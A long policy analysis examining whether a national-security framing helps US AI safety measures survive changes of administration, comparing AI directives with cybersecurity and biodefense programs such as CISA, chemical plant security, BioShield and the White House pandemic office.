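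In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57 percent of voters preferred a ban on local data centers to data centers with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center with AI guardrails, so about a third of the support depended on the absence of AI rules. But the guardrails included worker retraining as well as protection against extreme risks, and the poll can't show which of these lowered support for the ban.

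Lau and colleagues report that the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus attracted more than two dozen House members within weeks of the election. Republican Nathaniel Moran chairs the caucus with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Its members plan to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them.

### A vote-winner or a party cause

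One reading of the elections is that advocates no longer need to present AI safety as a security issue. Majorities of Republican voters support safety reviews, a real incident persuaded conservatives after executives' warnings had failed to, and a Republican was willing to help lead a caucus with "safety" in its title. If this reading is right, a future president of either party would have an electoral reason to keep safety measures.

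Alternatively, safety may be becoming a Democratic cause. Democrats gained majorities in Congress, their leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, and a Democrat may advance the FRONTIER Act, a major bill on frontier models, without its Republican co-author. Republicans who come to associate safety with those investigations may want to undo whatever the new Congress achieves, an outcome the security framing was supposed to prevent.

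The polls currently fit the first reading better, while the behavior of Congress fits the second. Both could hold for some time if Republican voters like safety rules but don't punish their representatives for opposing them. Politicians' views probably matter more for durability, at least until voters show that they will turn against politicians who repeal safety measures.

Pollsters could get better evidence by asking about data centers and AI safety separately in exit polls and recording which policy each voter wanted. They could also repeat the June 2026 questions after Democratic committees have held their hearings. If Republican support drops for a safety review but holds for national security testing, safety is becoming a partisan cause and the security label offers some protection against that. If support for both drops, Republicans are reacting to the Democrats behind the measures,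 and a new label won't help much.

An experiment could separate these effects sooner by randomly varying both the reason given for a measure and the party of its sponsor, while keeping the measure itself the same. In Congress, the number of Republicans who join the caucus and vote for its bills will show whether Moran is typical of his Republican colleagues.

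## Frame, legal form and bipartisan origin as rival explanations

Thanks to the annual defense bill, national security measures more often become statutes with votes from both parties, and Congress funds them generously. Any of these advantages could explain why security programs last, even if the security frame had no effect. So even if most of the American programs that both parties have kept for twenty years concerned national security, that would not show that their justification had kept them alive. Statisticians call this problem confounding. A factor connected with both the supposed cause and the result makes the two look related, whether or not one produces the other.

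Legal form is a difficult confounder because the frame may influence it. If a security argument gets a proposal into the defense bill, and the resulting statute lasts because statutes are hard to repeal, then the frame has contributed to its durability. A comparison restricted to statutes would miss this contribution. But advocates usually expect the frame to protect even a measure that a new president could end with a signature, and testing that requires comparing measures with the same legal form. If they are wrong, they should use whatever argument wins votes for a statute, and those who already have the votes would not make the statute more durable by changing their argument.

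### What helps agencies, orders and laws to last

Political scientists have studied the survival of government measures for decades, though rarely with frames in mind. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. He puts the share at 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis counted an agency as surviving if it had only changed its name or moved whole to another department, and as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on with some of the old work. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff moved to the US Geological Survey.

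Lewis used a Cox model to estimate what raised or lowered an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model estimates how much each factor multiplies that rate, without assuming how the rate changes as an agency ages. The figures below for war and for temporary agencies follow from his coefficients.

| Circumstance | Effect on an agency's risk of ending |
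|---|---|
| A statute created it, rather than executive action | About half the risk |
| The president is from a different party than when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| Control has passed completely from one party to the other | 236% higher |
| The country is at war | About 2.6 times as high |
| Its founders meant it to be temporary | About 3.7 times as high |
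| It has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

Legal form and party change both matter a great deal in these results. Lewis also tested budget size and again found no clear effect, but that test leaves out the more than 30 percent of agencies that had no budget line of their own. Many of those dealt with defense or foreign affairs, the areas that matter most here. He also had no variable for policy area, so he can't say whether a defense agency outlasts a welfare agency with the same legal basis. The result for war is awkward for advocates of a security frame. Lewis attributes it to presidents who reorganize the government to mobilize for war, and an AI office in the security bureaucracy could presumably be eliminated in such a reorganization.

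Executive orders are closer to most of the AI cases. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) applied similar methods to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The effect sizes below come from Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, an unsigned set of study notes, so they need some caution. The risk of revocation was 24 percent lower for orders on foreign policy, 30 percent lower for orders that relied on a recent statute, and 20 percent lower for orders from periods of divided government, when the opposing party held at least part of Congress.

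The foreign policy figure is the closest this research comes to measuring an advantage for security. But it groups orders by subject, and many foreign policy orders have nothing to do with a threat. Thrower's main results also weaken when one event is excluded. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders at once because they were obsolete or inactive, and these made up almost a quarter of all the revocations.

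Most executive orders survive a change of party, at least at first. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the same subject, counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year, nine Bush orders that Barack Obama revoked in his, and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked on taking office in 2017. Over the longer run, presidents altered half of the orders signed between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31 percent. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced an opposing Congress or public disapproval. A Democrat who took office in 2029 with a friendly Congress and good poll ratings would therefore face relatively few constraints on changing Trump's AI orders.

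Domestic programs show a similar party effect. In a 2010 article on the lives and deaths of federal programs, Berry, Burden and Howell found that domestic programs begun between 1971 and 2003 fared worse as the party makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them. They left out defense, so their work can't show whether security programs follow the same pattern.

Evidence on laws suggests that bipartisan origin may make them less durable. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amends significant laws and found that those passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones, which could entrench their preferred policies. An amendment may strengthen a law, so this is not evidence that bipartisan laws end sooner. It does suggest that a law both parties accept may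 be a vague compromise that later majorities want to reopen.

If the study notes are right, Thrower found the opposite for executive orders, which lasted longer when they were issued under divided government. Both results can be true. A president who expects trouble from Congress may write a moderate order that his successor has little reason to revoke, while legislators who disagree may pass a law that satisfies nobody for long. The benefit of bipartisan origin for an AI measure therefore probably depends on whether the parties agreed on what it should do or only on passing something.

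An executive measure can also outlast the president who issued it by strengthening the people who benefit from it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* develops a formal model in which a sympathetic president acts alone on behalf of a weak interest group, the group gains power, and opposition to the policy softens. A testing program that supports a new industry of AI auditors might last for this reason, whatever its official justification. Other measures last because nobody can undo their effects. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but the miles already built remained.

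### An order and a statute over eight years

Some arithmetic shows how large a frame's effect would have to be to compete with legal form. The risks here are invented. An executive order has a 5 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 30 percent chance in a year when the presidency changes party. For a statute the risks are 2 percent and 8 percent. Over eight years with one change of party, the chances of survival are:

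Order: 0.95^7 × 0.70 ≈ 0.49

Statute: 0.98^7 × 0.92 ≈ 0.80

A frame could close this gap by lowering the order's risks, but it would have to lower them a lot.

| Measure | Risk in an ordinary year | Risk when the party changes | Chance of lasting eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 5% | 30% | 49% |
| Order, both risks 24% lower | 3.8% | 22.8% | 59% |
| Order, no risk at the change of party | 5% | 0% | 70% |
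| Order, both risks halved | 2.5% | 15% | 71% |
| Order, both risks cut by about two-thirds | 1.7% | 10% | 80% |
| Statute | 2% | 8% | 80% |

The 24 percent reduction is the figure reported for foreign policy orders. If a security frame helped an AI order as much, the order's chance of surviving would rise by 10 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with the statute. A frame that worked only at the change of party could not close the whole gap, however persuasive the new president found it, because the order could still be revoked in the other seven years.

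The conclusion depends on the invented risks. Those for the order are high compared with the historical data, in which presidents revoked only 31 percent of orders over much longer periods. Such high risks are reasonable for a prominent order that the other party has campaigned against, but too pessimistic for a routine one. The risks for the statute may also be too low. If they were half those of the order, roughly the ratio that Lewis found for agencies, the statute would have a 71 percent chance of survival, and a frame that halved the order's risks would give the order the same chance. No study has found a frame with an effect that large.

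A statute is much harder to obtain than an order, so an advocate who must choose between a security-framed order this year and a small chance of a statute later may sensibly take the order.

### Eleven AI measures

The main AI measures from before January 2025 have now been through at least one change of party in the White House.

| Measure | Main frame | Legal form | Bipartisan vote? | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
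| Trump's AI orders, 2019 and 2020 | Competitiveness and public trust | Executive orders | No vote | Biden left both in force |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Competitiveness | Statute | Yes | Remained law after both changes of party |
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | National security | Regulation | No vote | Trump kept them but allowed sales of some chips |
| Outbound investment order, August 2023 | National security | Executive order and regulation | No vote | Trump kept it, and Congress passed a statute on the subject in December 2025 |
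| Order 14110 on AI, October 2023 | Safety and rights, with some national security | Executive order | No vote | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| US testing institute, 2023 | Safety, later national security | Commerce Department decision | No vote | Still exists, under its third name |
| Bulk data order, February 2024 | National security | Executive order and regulation | No vote | Trump's Justice Department put the rules into effect in April 2025 |
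| Guidance on civilian agencies' use of AI, March 2024 | Safety and rights | White House budget office memorandum | No vote | The budget office replaced it in April 2025 but kept many procedures |
| National Security Memorandum on AI, October 2024 | National security | Presidential memorandum | No vote | Trump did not revoke it with Order 14110 and signed an AI memorandum of his own in June 2026 |
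| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | National security | Regulation | No vote | The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025 |
| AI infrastructure order, January 2025 | National security and competitiveness | Executive order | No vote | Trump revoked it in July 2025 but still promoted data centers |

The National AI Initiative Act is the only one of these measures that began as a statute, and the only one that passed with votes from both parties. The table therefore can't separate the effect of legal form from that of bipartisan origin. It also has no security-framed statute to compare with the Act.

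Of the six measures with a mainly national security frame, three clearly survived the change of party in 2025, two ended within seven months, and it is unclear whether the memorandum survived. The other executive measures also had mixed fates. Biden kept Trump's two orders. Trump kept the testing institute but revoked Order 14110, and his budget office rewrote the guidance for civilian agencies. These counts show no sign of a large advantage for the security frame, though a different choice of measures could easily change them.

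The diffusion rule and the infrastructure order both failed because the parties disagreed about their content, even though they shared the justification. The diffusion rule capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy, so it restricted American companies' sales to many friendly governments as well as to rivals. The new administration agreed with the rule's general purpose, which was to keep the United States ahead, but thought the rule was a bad way to achieve it. The disagreement over the infrastructure order was narrower. The order tied the construction of data centers on federal land to clean power, and Trump's team wanted fossil fuels to count too.

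### Biden's directives under Trump

Biden's directives make a better comparison, because they have the same author, the same successor and similar legal force. Order 14110, the broadest of them, covered civil rights, consumers, workers and the government's own use of AI as well as safety testing. As Shaw explains, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national defense, to make AI companies report to the government. Relying on that law did not protect the order. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, together with 77 other orders and memorandums.

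Trump kept the two orders aimed at foreign rivals. The outbound investment order restricts American investment in Chinese firms that develop AI, advanced chips and quantum technology, and the bulk data order limits sales of Americans' sensitive data to China and other countries of concern. Their survival fits the security-frame explanation, but they also differed from Order 14110 in other ways. They mainly burdened people doing business with foreign rivals, whereas Order 14110 placed duties on American AI developers, who could complain to a sympathetic White House. By the time Trump took office, the Treasury's investment rules were in force and the Justice Department had completed its data rules, but the Commerce Department had only proposed Order 14110's reporting rules for AI companies. In addition, no party had promised its voters to repeal the two surviving orders.

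The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI is the most useful test of the claim because Biden's Order 14110 required it and it dealt with many of the same risks. It named the US testing institute as the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. A senior official described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release and to write guidance for developers on managing risks. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months after the change of president, so Trump's officials would decide how much of the work to do.

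Trump left the memorandum in place when he revoked Order 14110. On the same day he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums within 45 days and recommend which to rescind. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Order 14110, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The White House does not appear to have announced in 2025 any decision to rescind the AI memorandum. In June 2026 Trump signed an AI order and a memorandum of his own, which gave agencies new instructions.

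The memorandum therefore formally outlasted the order, but it is much harder to establish how far it stayed in effect in practice, because part of it was classified and much of the work belonged to intelligence and defense agencies that don't publish what they do. A new president had less reason to revoke it formally, since it placed no duties on companies and few voters had heard of it. Its survival fits the idea that new leaders accept security measures, but it fits equally well with the idea that they seldom bother to repeal measures that place no burden on their supporters.

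Two less prominent texts allow a closer comparison. In March 2024 the White House budget office told civilian agencies how to manage the risks of their own AI systems, largely to protect safety and rights. That October the White House issued a companion framework to the memorandum, with similar instructions for national security systems. Both texts required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, keep lists of their AI uses and take extra precautions with the riskiest ones. CSIS notes that the White House kept the framework separate from the memorandum partly to make it easier to amend.

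The budget office replaced the civilian guidance in April 2025, while the national security framework remained in effect that spring. The security frame may have helped keep it in place. But the new civilian guidance kept the chief AI officers, the lists of AI uses and the extra precautions for uses it called high-impact, and dropped much of the language about equity. Most of the safety procedures survived without a security justification. This supports Dean Ball's view that Republicans objected mainly to what Biden had bundled with technical risk.

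### Too few presidents

A real effect of framing could easily go undetected in so few cases. In the illustration, a security frame raises an order's chance of lasting eight years from 49 to 59 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need roughly 390 security-framed orders and 390 others. No country has made nearly that many AI measures.

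Even this figure depends on the false assumption that each order's fate is a separate event. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's directives in one order, just as Reagan had revoked hundreds of old orders. The fates of AI measures since 2019 depend largely on the choices of two incoming presidents. Biden may have kept Trump's orders because AI was not yet a party issue in 2021, and Trump may have revoked Order 14110 because it had become one by 2025. More measures from the same two handovers would add little information about how a third president would behave.

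Trump's AI directives since January 2025, some framed around security and others around competitiveness, have not yet been through a change of party in the White House. Before then, Congress may turn some of them into statutes, most likely those on security, in which case researchers would again be unable to separate the effect of the framing from that of the law. The fairest comparison will be between the security and competitiveness directives that are still only executive orders when a Democrat takes office.

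## Cybersecurity and biodefense programs across US administrations

American presidents have justified cybersecurity and biodefense programs on national security grounds for more than twenty years, so these programs have been through changes in the party holding the presidency that most AI measures have not. Their record can show whether a security frame is enough to keep a program working, and what ends programs that have one. It doesn't allow a comparison with how the same programs would have fared under a safety frame, because nearly all of them had a security frame from the start.

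### Cybersecurity orders from Obama to Trump

In February 2013 Barack Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework of good cybersecurity practice for companies that run critical infrastructure. Donald Trump undid much of Obama's work but extended this part. His May 2017 order required every federal agency to use the NIST framework to manage its cyber risk, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2017) explained. The trade group CCIA noted that Trump's instructions on critical infrastructure also rested on Obama's order.

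Joe Biden added stricter rules. His May 2021 order followed a Russian intrusion into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. NIST responded with practices for secure software development, and the White House budget office then told agencies to have their vendors confirm in writing that they followed those practices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). On January 16, 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed another order that tightened the vendor rules and covered encryption, digital identity and AI.

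Trump left Biden's cybersecurity order off the long list of Biden directives he revoked on his first day, even though an order signed so late in a term is easy to revoke. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought this was probably because the two administrations agreed on much of cybersecurity. In June 2025, Trump amended the order with line edits that left the rest of Biden's text in force (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*, 2025).

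| Subject | What Trump kept | What Trump struck |
|---|---|---|
| Software | New NIST guidance on secure development and on patches | Contract terms requiring vendors to send proof of secure development to the government's cyber agency for checking |
| Federal contractors | Security labels on consumer devices sold to the government, from January 2027 | New minimum cybersecurity practices |
| Encryption | Support for a newer encryption protocol by January 2030 | A requirement that agencies ask for quantum-resistant encryption when they buy technology |
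| Threat hunting | The cyber agency's access to other agencies' detection tools | Only the word "novel", which had limited the threats it could look for |
| Digital identity | Nothing | The whole section |
| AI | Tracking of vulnerabilities in AI software | A pilot that would have used AI to defend energy infrastructure, and priority for research on securing AI systems |

Trump mostly kept instructions for protecting the government itself and removed duties on its suppliers. He also removed research on the security of AI systems, even though it was clearly not a civil rights measure.

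The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called cybersecurity too important to be "a mere political football" and accused Biden of sneaking distracting issues into cybersecurity policy. It claimed the digital identity provisions in his executive order would help illegal immigrants obtain public benefits. Jeremy Grant, coordinator of an industry coalition on digital identity, told Biometric Update that the order had not required the government to issue digital IDs to anybody. Trump also restricted cyber sanctions to foreign persons, supposedly to stop officials from using them against domestic political opponents. The Congressional Research Service found no case in which the government had imposed such sanctions on a domestic person.

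The older vendor rules survived these edits because Trump had removed only Biden's additions to them. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that the budget office rescinded the older rules too seven months later, in January 2026, and left each agency to decide what to ask of its suppliers. By March 2026, less regulation was official policy. The Record's *New White House cyber strategy pledges to ease regulations* describes a four-page national strategy that promised lighter regulation and more offensive operations against hackers.

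This line of orders is still the best evidence in either field that a security frame helps policy last. Three presidents from two parties built on one another's texts for twelve years, and Trump kept Biden's last-minute cyber order on the day he revoked Biden's main AI order. However, the two orders differed in content as well as frame. Much of the cyber order was routine technical work on federal networks, and no party had campaigned against it. The Congressional Research Service also notes that many of the efforts in the cyber order never started, so some of what Trump kept had no practical effect.

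### An agency that lost a third of its staff

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by permanent statute in November 2018, with support from both parties and no recorded vote against it. Trump, who returned to office in 2025, signed the law. CISA was framed as a security agency. It defends civilian federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure protect theirs. By 2024 its budget was about $3 billion a year.

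After the 2020 election, Christopher Krebs, director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), publicly vouched for the security of the vote, and Trump fired him. Republicans later accused the agency of censorship because it had worked with social media companies to address false claims about elections. Trump officials cited this charge when they argued for a smaller agency, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

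Roughly 1,000 people left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the first months of Trump's second term, about 600 of them through a buyout offer. The president's budget for fiscal year 2026 asked Congress to cut almost $500 million and 1,083 posts, from 3,732 to 2,649. House appropriators proposed a smaller cut of about $135 million, but this did little for staffing because most of the departures had already happened. CISA also ended its funding for outside election security programs, and some of its staff reportedly went to work on immigration enforcement.

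In 2026 the administration changed course and gave CISA new duties as AI systems became better at finding software flaws. In June it ordered the agency to issue binding instructions on protecting federal systems. That month the agency was making nearly 200 job offers, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026), and the homeland security secretary said it probably needed around 600 more people. Recruitment was slow. IBTimes UK reports that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances in September. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the White House announced on November 25 that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more, but that staffing was nearly 1,000 below its January 2025 level according to a congressional hearing a week earlier.

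Rebuilding the workforce won't necessarily restore the agency's former role. In October 2026 it published a strategy that drops its "all-hazards" approach, which covered storms and accidents as well as attacks, in favor of protecting the most essential infrastructure against adversaries. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which relies on trade press reports, says the strategy does not identify which services will lose resources. The agency also still had an acting director, although CSC 2.0 (2025), the successor to a cyber policy commission set up by Congress, had argued that cyber bodies need stable, Senate-confirmed leaders.

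A supporter of the security frame could argue that the administration was able to rebuild the agency without embarrassment because it had rejected only the agency's record, not its mission. That seems right, and it may give such an agency an advantage over one whose whole purpose a new government dislikes. But it took more than a year, and the rebuilding came amid attacks on water systems and alarm about AI-enabled hacking, which would have put pressure on any administration.

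### The board that investigated hacks

Biden's 2021 cyber order also set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts who investigated major intrusions, much as transport investigators study plane crashes. The board had no basis in statute and no budget of its own, and it could not compel companies to give evidence. The administration asked Congress to write it into law, but Congress did not. In 2024 the board severely criticized Microsoft in a report on the security failures that let Chinese hackers into officials' email.

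On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state operation that had broken into American telephone networks. Few subjects fit a security framing better, and the new administration named China as the most persistent cyber threat. It still stopped the investigation, apparently without judging the board's merits, since the same instruction covered every committee.

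In November 2026, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican in the House, proposed something similar, with the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres as a co-sponsor. According to ExecutiveGov, their bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to investigate major incidents, including attacks involving AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have no regulatory powers. If the bill passes, the work will resume with better legal protection after a gap of at least two years, too late to finish the Salt Typhoon investigation while the evidence was fresh.

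### A popular law with an expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA, protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government. Congress passed it under Obama with large majorities from both parties, and it remained in force through the changes of administration in 2017, 2021 and January 2025. However, the act included a sunset clause that would end it after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

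The clause took effect on September 30, 2025, on the eve of a government shutdown. Congress revived the law through January 2026 when it reopened the government in November. The law lapsed again for a few days until Trump signed a spending law on February 3 that renewed it through September, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Another stopgap moved the deadline to December 11, 2026. The House passed it by 370 votes to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

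Those majorities voted for a bill to keep the whole government open, so their votes are weak evidence of support for the sharing law itself. But the law has no organized opposition either. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, as the main obstacle to a long-term renewal. He wants the renewal to address his concerns about free speech.

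The damage from the lapses is hard to measure. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* concluded that the first lapse probably had a limited effect on data sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to renew the law soon and retroactively, in which case a longer lapse would do more harm. Newer programs now depend on the law too. In 2026 the Treasury set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and agencies find and fix software vulnerabilities. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 law's protections and would be at risk without them.

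MeriTalk reports that the House included a renewal of the law through 2035 in its version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill, and that 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep it. But the disputes over spending and Iran were still holding up the bill, and in mid-November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. The law had reached its fourth expiry date in fifteen months, although hardly anyone in Congress wants to end it.

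### How the chemical security program died

Terrorists could attack a chemical plant to release toxic gas, or steal chemicals from it to make explosives. In October 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security regulate plants that hold dangerous quantities of these chemicals. Under the resulting Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, plants reported what they held. The department sorted them by risk and required the most dangerous ones to adopt security plans. Inspectors checked the plans, and the government checked people with access to the sites against its list of suspected terrorists. The program cost tens of millions of dollars a year and eventually covered about 3,200 sites.

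Congress first authorized the program for only three years. It then extended the program through spending laws, passed a four-year authorization in December 2014, and extended it again in 2019 and 2020. The George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all ran it in much the same way, and the main chemical industry association supported it. For nearly seventeen years, the program was a good example of what advocates hope security framing can do.

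The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program was due to expire on July 28, 2023. On July 25 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. The Senate was about to leave for its August recess, so the bill's supporters asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without days of debate and votes unless a senator objects. Senator Rand Paul objected, mainly because he thought the program might duplicate other federal rules, and the program expired. Inspectors could no longer enter chemical plants without the owners' agreement, and the government stopped checking names against the terrorist watchlist. It had been receiving about 9,000 names a month. Two years later Congress still had not revived the program.

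Party control did not change that summer, and Paul had not persuaded his colleagues. Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote before or after the recess and would almost certainly have won it, but they never set aside the time. The security framing had produced agreement on the program but not much urgency, and a program that nearly everyone supports may still be nobody's priority.

Chemical plants also allow a rare comparison between security and safety framing. Since the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency has regulated many of the same kinds of site to prevent accidental chemical releases. Its program rests on the Clean Air Act, has no sunset clause, and covers nearly 12,000 facilities. The program has divided the parties much more than the security program ever did. The Obama administration tightened the rules in January 2017, the Trump administration removed most of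 the changes in 2019, the Biden administration restored and extended those changes in 2024, and the second Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would revise the rules again.

The content of the safety program changed with the presidency while the security program stayed steady, as proponents of a security frame would expect. But the safety program still exists, and its opponents would have to win a repeal to end it, whereas Congress had to renew the security program every few years to keep it from expiring. If advocates could choose only one of these protections, having no expiry date looks more valuable than a security frame.

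### Money for vaccines and drugs

Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox, because hardly anyone would buy them unless there was an attack. The Bush administration addressed this problem with Project BioShield. Under a 2004 law, which the Senate passed 99 to 0 and the House 414 to 2, the government could promise to buy such products before they were ready.

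Congress set aside $5.6 billion in advance to fund the program for ten years. This protection was unusually strong because the program did not need new funding each year, but Congress later withdrew more than $2 billion of the money or moved it to other purposes. In 2006, the government canceled the program's first large contract, an $877.5 million deal with a small company called VaxGen for an anthrax vaccine, after the company missed deadlines.

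Congress responded in December 2006 with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA pays for the expensive late stages of development, where VaxGen had failed. When BioShield's ten-year fund ran out, Congress continued the program through annual appropriations. In fiscal year 2024, BioShield received $825 million and BARDA's development work received just over $1 billion. Both programs have continued through every change of the president's party since 2009, and BARDA's staff helped the first Trump administration finance Covid-19 vaccines. Of all the cases here, these two programs have best kept both their names and their functions.

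The security frame helped start BioShield, but part of the reason it lasted is that its purchases gave contractors a stake in the program. The maker of a smallpox drug with only one customer will defend that customer's budget. The chemical program had no supporters with so much at stake.

The preparedness act needs periodic renewal. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019 but missed the 2023 deadline. Republicans and Democrats on the responsible House committee disagreed about whether the bill should also address drug shortages, and several of the act's authorities lapsed at the end of September. Negotiators put a renewal into a large spending bill in December 2024. Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked that bill for reasons that had little to do with biodefense, and congressional leaders dropped most of its health provisions.

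BARDA continued to operate because its central powers did not expire and Congress kept funding it. Many American programs run for years after their authorizations formally expire, since an appropriation is usually enough to keep them going. The chemical program lost its legal power to regulate, which funding could not replace. A sunset clause would therefore pose less risk to a testing program that only spends money on willing companies than to one that can give companies orders.

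BARDA was not fully insulated from politics. In 2025 the health department, led by the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., canceled a large contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine and then wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The same technology had produced the leading Covid-19 vaccines during Trump's first term. BARDA kept its director, whom KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed in November 2026, but it could no longer back mRNA vaccines, which many scientists regard as the fastest way to respond to a new virus.

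### The White House pandemic office

An outbreak involves health, defense, intelligence and agriculture officials, and somebody at the White House has to coordinate them. Administrations of both parties have closed the separate office for this or merged it into another unit. Bill Clinton created one in the National Security Council in 1998. George W. Bush closed it in 2001 and brought it back after that year's attacks. Obama's staff merged it into another unit in 2009, then recreated it after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, folded it into a unit that also dealt with weapons proliferation. Trump's aides said this was tidier and kept the expertise. Covid-19 arrived less than two years later, and Biden restored the office in January 2021.

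All these versions were part of the president's own national security staff, so they clearly had a national security framing, but each existed only as long as a president wanted it. In December 2022 Congress tried a stronger legal basis by creating an office in statute. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, attached to a spending law with bipartisan support, established an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House, with a director appointed by the president and a duty to report to Congress.

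Trump called the pandemic preparedness office "a way of giving out pork" during his 2024 campaign. He had no power to abolish it, but the Biden-era staff left, its head resigned, and by the summer of 2025 it was empty, according to The New Republic's *Trump's Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person*. In July 2026, during a severe Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Trump appointed as its only employee Sara Brenner, a Food and Drug Administration official who has questioned Covid-19 vaccines.

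SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) counts 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026. Its figures may differ from other counts because of Rachel Idowu, who was working with Brenner but belonged to the National Security Council. Either way, the office was a small fraction of what Congress had paid for. Trump's opponents were not the only critics. *Dismantling by Attrition (Part 3)*, published in Malone News, the newsletter of the prominent Covid-19 vaccine critic Robert Malone, condemned the emptying of an office that Congress had required by law. It quoted the Georgetown law professor Lawrence Gostin, who had said that a president can't dismantle an agency Congress has set up, though Trump did not formally dismantle the office.

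The losses went beyond this office. Biden's White House had up to 30 people working on biological security, but under Trump, at times nobody did so full time, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*. Teams at the Department of Homeland Security and in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies also broke up. One former official told the Post that the White House had damaged its ability to make any policy with "staying power". By August 2026 the administration was holding briefings with OpenAI about biological risks from AI, and a spokesperson said it had been working on policy for more than a year. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to rebuild the White House's capacity.

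This is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders keep any program they regard as national security. Defending the country against engineered pathogens is a clear security purpose. But by 2025 many Republicans associated pandemic policy with lockdowns, vaccine mandates and the officials behind them. The word "pandemic" in the office's name may have mattered more to them than "biodefense" in its predecessor's name.

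### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom pieces of DNA by mail. Suppliers can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and check that suspicious orders come from legitimate customers. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance on this in 2010, and many large suppliers followed it. But suppliers that did not screen could still sell to anyone, and they had lower costs.

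Biden tried to close this gap in his October 2023 AI order by attaching a condition to federal research funding. In 2024 his science office published a framework under which researchers with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. Suppliers would at first check sequences of at least 200 DNA letters. The minimum would drop to 50 in October 2026, because a customer could otherwise order a pathogen in short pieces and join them. The requirement was due to take effect in the spring of 2025.

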